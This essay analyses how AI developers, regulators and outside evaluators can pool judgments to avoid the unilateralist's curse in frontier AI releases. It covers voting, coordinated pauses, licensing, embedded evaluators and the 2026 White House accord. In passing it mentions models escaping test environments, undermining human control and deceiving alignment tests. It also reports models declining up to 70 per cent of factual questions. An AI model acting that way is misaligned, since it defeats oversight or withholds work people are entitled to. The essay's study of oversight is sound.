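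### A vote among those who could act

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three norms for people able to act alone. The first is to defer to existing laws and customs that prevent unilateral action. For example, after two studies that some thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for findings open to misuse. Where no such law or custom exists, the second norm is to promote a majority vote among everyone able to act, accept the result and encourage the others to accept it. In the standard example, a majority vote would reduce false approvals from 57.8 to 3.1 per cent.

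A vote of developers alone is skewed if people who thought frontier AI too dangerous never became developers. Suppose all five developers therefore overrate a step's value by 1.5. A majority of them approves the step worth −1 about 83 per cent of the time. If six equally competent outsiders without the bias also vote, a majority of the eleven approves it 21 per cent of the time. But the outsiders can be equally competent only if the developers show them the evidence.

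Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone competent to judge the step, or to everyone it affects. They imagine a case in which two of the three agents able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions of people affected are against. For frontier AI, including everyone competent to judge would bring in independent evaluators, and including everyone affected would bring in governments. They leave the choice open, noting only that it is usually easy to identify who is able to act.

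It also leaves open what to do about a member who wants to vote but won't be bound by the result. Suppose four developers bind themselves to a vote that requires three approvals, and the fifth follows its own estimate. The bad step goes ahead 17.1 per cent of the time. Giving the fifth developer a vote doesn't change this figure. If it favours the step, it goes ahead anyway, and if it is opposed, the step still needs three approvals from the other four. The case for excluding it is that a vote would let it influence the others without giving up any of its own freedom, and exclusion might encourage it to accept the vote as binding.

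Four developers can therefore get most of the benefit of pooling without the fifth, but only if the fifth is no more optimistic than they are. A company that refuses to join may well be the one most eager to proceed. If it overrates the step by 1.5, the bad step goes ahead 69.6 per cent of the time, even though the other four have agreed to pool their judgments.

The paper takes its example of a new procedure for group decisions from biology. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

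The biologists decided by consensus, which is closer to unanimity than to a majority vote, because work stays suspended until nearly everyone accepts the conditions for restarting it. Pausing was easier for them because few had products to sell and many depended on the same public funders. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made safety guidelines a condition of its grants. AI companies raise their own money and lose revenue while they wait, so a similar pause would be harder to agree on and enforce.

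### One alarming result stops everyone

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that would not need a vote each time. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work. They study the danger, add safeguards and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or the law.

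If one developer's unfavourable estimate is enough to stop all five, the group follows its most pessimistic member and stops the good step in the standard example 57.8 per cent of the time, as it would if every developer had a veto. A false alarm does less harm here, because a pause can end once further tests show that the danger was not real.

Developers could also reduce false alarms by requiring a worse estimate to trigger the pause. If only an estimate below −1 counts, at least one of the five raises an alarm over the good step 10.9 per cent of the time, and all five miss the bad step 3.1 per cent of the time. The scheme is as good as a majority vote at stopping the bad step, but it still interrupts the good step more often.

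These figures assume that developers look equally hard for danger, whatever the consequences of finding it. A developer that would have to halt its most profitable work if it found a danger has a reason to test less thoroughly, while one that has fallen behind has a reason to raise an alarm. A shared auditor would help with both problems.

No such procedure existed in September 2026, when Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon while OpenAI's training of its most capable models was still paused. OpenAI had paused because of failures in its own safeguards, so Google may have had good reason to continue.

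### Joint refusals and competition law

Developers who agree to hold back together may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to sell a product is likely to attract scrutiny. Public safety is a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the ban, declining to consider whether competition itself was harmful because Congress had already decided in favour of it.

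Competition authorities have reason to distrust such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI companies that meet to discuss safety could likewise agree to do less safety work.

It is less clear which agreements between AI developers the law would allow. Competitors often write technical standards together, and courts judge many such agreements case by case. Warning a rival about a dangerous test result is easier to defend than jointly withholding a product. Companies may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all, and a government could exempt safety pauses or order one itself. Without such an exemption or order, competition law favours the rule that produces the curse, because each company can lawfully withhold a product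 alone but can't be sure that it may agree with the others to do so.

Bostrom and colleagues' third norm, which needs no agreement, is that each developer goes ahead only if it expects a majority of those able to act would vote in favour. It has to guess what its rivals think, but their published risk reports and decisions offer some evidence. Developers may overestimate how many others share their view, but according to the paper, the norm would still help as long as the keenest developers realise they are unusually optimistic.

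### A licence for the next training run

A public body could refuse permission to all developers without any agreement between them. Davidson and Hadshar, who oppose a single Western project, suggest in Forethought's analysis that developers might need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI. They propose this to stop several projects from cutting corners on safety as they race. It would also mean that one body, rather than many developers, judges the steps that need approval.

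A licensing body does better than a consolidated project with equally good judgment, because a bad step goes ahead only if at least one developer wants to take it and the body then agrees. With five developers and a body as accurate as each of them, the bad step goes ahead 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.9 per cent for a single project. Both arrangements miss a good step 15.9 per cent of the time. But if the body accepts the applicant's estimate, the bad step goes ahead 57.8 per cent of the time, as it would without a licensing body.

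The developers can also contest the body's estimate. A company that has trained similar models can publish conflicting test results or show that an official test measures the wrong thing, and a rival can object to an approval. In a consolidated project, the people with this knowledge would work for the organisation whose judgment they were questioning. The public body still needs the confidence to resist applicants who know more than it does and can afford better lawyers.

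Under national licensing, each government still makes its own judgment. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described possible functions for international bodies, including audits, certificates and licences. They doubted that standards could keep up with the technology and thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult. But they also thought rival powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems, which could make a limited agreement possible.

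Licensing training runs would address some dangers that a release licence would come too late to prevent, such as a model escaping its test environment or a company's own staff misusing it. But a developer can't test a model that it hasn't trained. The body would have to judge from smaller models and the developer's precautions, so its estimates might be less accurate than ones made just before release. Requiring a second approval before release would help with this but would also lead to more false refusals.

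### Testing each other's models

Developers can also share evidence while still making their own decisions. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which limited their mistakes but also made them less useful.

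The exercise exposed each company's models to tests that the company had not designed, which can reveal errors that repeating its own tests would miss. The models were already on public sale, so the exercise didn't act as a check on their release, and each company remained free to ignore what the other found.

A rival's stake in the result is often the opposite of the developer's. Forethought lists scrutiny of competitors' systems among the benefits of competition, since a company can gain customers by exposing a fault in another's product. That makes rivals useful critics, although their findings may be too harsh. If companies regularly tested each other's models, their findings could instead be too lenient, because each would know that the other would soon be testing its models in turn.

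Testing before release would be more useful but harder to arrange. A company would have to show its unreleased model to a competitor, which could learn its commercial secrets and launch date. This is one reason to give the job to outside evaluators who don't build frontier models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. An evaluator has to work inside the company to see these dangers.

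Evaluators who review documents from outside depend on what the company gives them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages left out of the public version of the report, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. This is much more than the public can see, but most of it is Anthropic's own account of the risk.

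In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic began doing so in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

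CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing the redacted content.

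Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is leading another evaluation that Anthropic will pay for. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet.

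OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces that the company's four outside assessors are starting work. METR may set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, within the access the two organisations agree on. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

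Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will spend four months looking at whether models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

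Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. METR's assignment is also narrower than the one it proposed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

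Restrictions on talking to staff matter because employees can point evaluators to dangers that nobody thought to list in the agreement. An evaluator that sees only the records it requests may miss the same dangers the company missed. The right to report what it couldn't check partly helps, because readers can then tell a clean result from an incomplete search.

None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop or delay a training run or a release. Evaluators can embarrass a company, warn its board or give a regulator reason to act, but they don't meet the last of the three conditions for an independent check. OpenAI also limited what its assessors could do by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it announced their appointment, before the new assessments could have produced results.

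Public authorities have some power to stop a company, but mostly after it has acted. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to have a general-purpose model restricted or withdrawn from the European market, but developers don't need the Commission's approval before release. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents, over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". A lawsuit may make a company more careful with its next system, but it doesn't provide a second estimate of that system's risk.

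### What the White House accord adds

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside evaluation to more companies, but on looser terms. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

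The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. This could keep the auditors' errors more independent than a standard test would, but it also lets a company look for a lenient auditor. The companies will meet to develop standards. No Chinese developer signed the accord.

The auditors' task is also narrow. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully report that every control works at a company far too willing to release dangerous systems. The board committee comes closest to being able to delay a release, but it belongs to the company and its members answer to the owners.

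Even if auditors judged the value of each release, any one developer could still proceed. The table compares this arrangement with the others for five developers in the standard example. All errors are independent, and auditors and the licensing body are as accurate as the developers.

| Arrangement | Bad step (V = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V = +1) never happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | 57.8% | 0.01% |
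| Each has its own auditor and heeds half its objections | 38.3% | 0.06% |
| Four are bound by a vote needing three approvals, the fifth is not | 17.1% | 1.9% |
| Each has its own auditor, which can veto | 12.0% | 0.2% |
| One licensing body must approve | 9.2% | 15.9% |

If auditors can only advise, the group's rate stays well above a single judge's 15.9 per cent, even if companies accept half of the auditors' objections. Giving the auditors a veto would bring the rate below a single judge's while still allowing almost every good step. These results assume that the auditors judge separately. If all five developers used the same auditor, and it reached the same judgment about each of them, the figures would match the licensing body's. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so real auditors would fall somewhere between these two cases.

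The accord allows for stronger rules later, noting that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Codifying the current steps would make outside audits compulsory without giving the auditors a veto.

### When a rival's release loosens the rules

The companies' safety frameworks contain provisions that work against pooling. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

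The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It presents its measures partly as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

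The developers have serious reasons for these provisions. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan a cyberattack, a second model that refuses their requests prevents little harm and may inconvenience honest users. Anthropic has argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. A company that stops alone also gives up revenue and perhaps influence over what happens next.

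The first reason applies to misuse much better than to loss of control. An attacker can choose the least protected model, so one weak model undermines everyone's safeguards. But a rival's failure to monitor its AI agents doesn't make another company's agents safer. If each unmonitored system could cause a disaster on its own, every company that relaxes its monitoring adds a new risk.

Such clauses can spread one company's mistake to the others. Suppose five developers each decide whether a system needs a costly safeguard, and each has a 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly leaving it out. If they decide separately, an average of 0.8 systems lack the safeguard. If all five follow the most permissive judgment and drop the safeguard as soon as one does, there is a 57.8 per cent chance that every system lacks it, and the average rises to 2.9. The chance that at least one developer makes the mistake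 is the same in both cases.

Testing whether each change adds much risk may not prevent this. Suppose the first unprotected system creates a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each further one adds one percentage point. Each of the other four developers can say its own decision adds little risk, yet together they raise the total to 9 per cent. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards in response, but they could still end up well below its original standard.

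A policy of pausing only when a company has a significant lead has a different weakness. The unilateralist's curse appears only when several companies reach the same level. None of them then has a significant lead, so the policy does not require any of them to pause.

Developers could reverse these conditions. A company could promise to keep a safeguard, or delay a release, for as long as named rivals did the same, and have an outside evaluator confirm the rivals' compliance. Each company would then have less reason to fear that its restraint only helped a competitor. But matching promises to withhold products closely resemble agreements that competition law restricts, so the companies would probably need a government's permission first.
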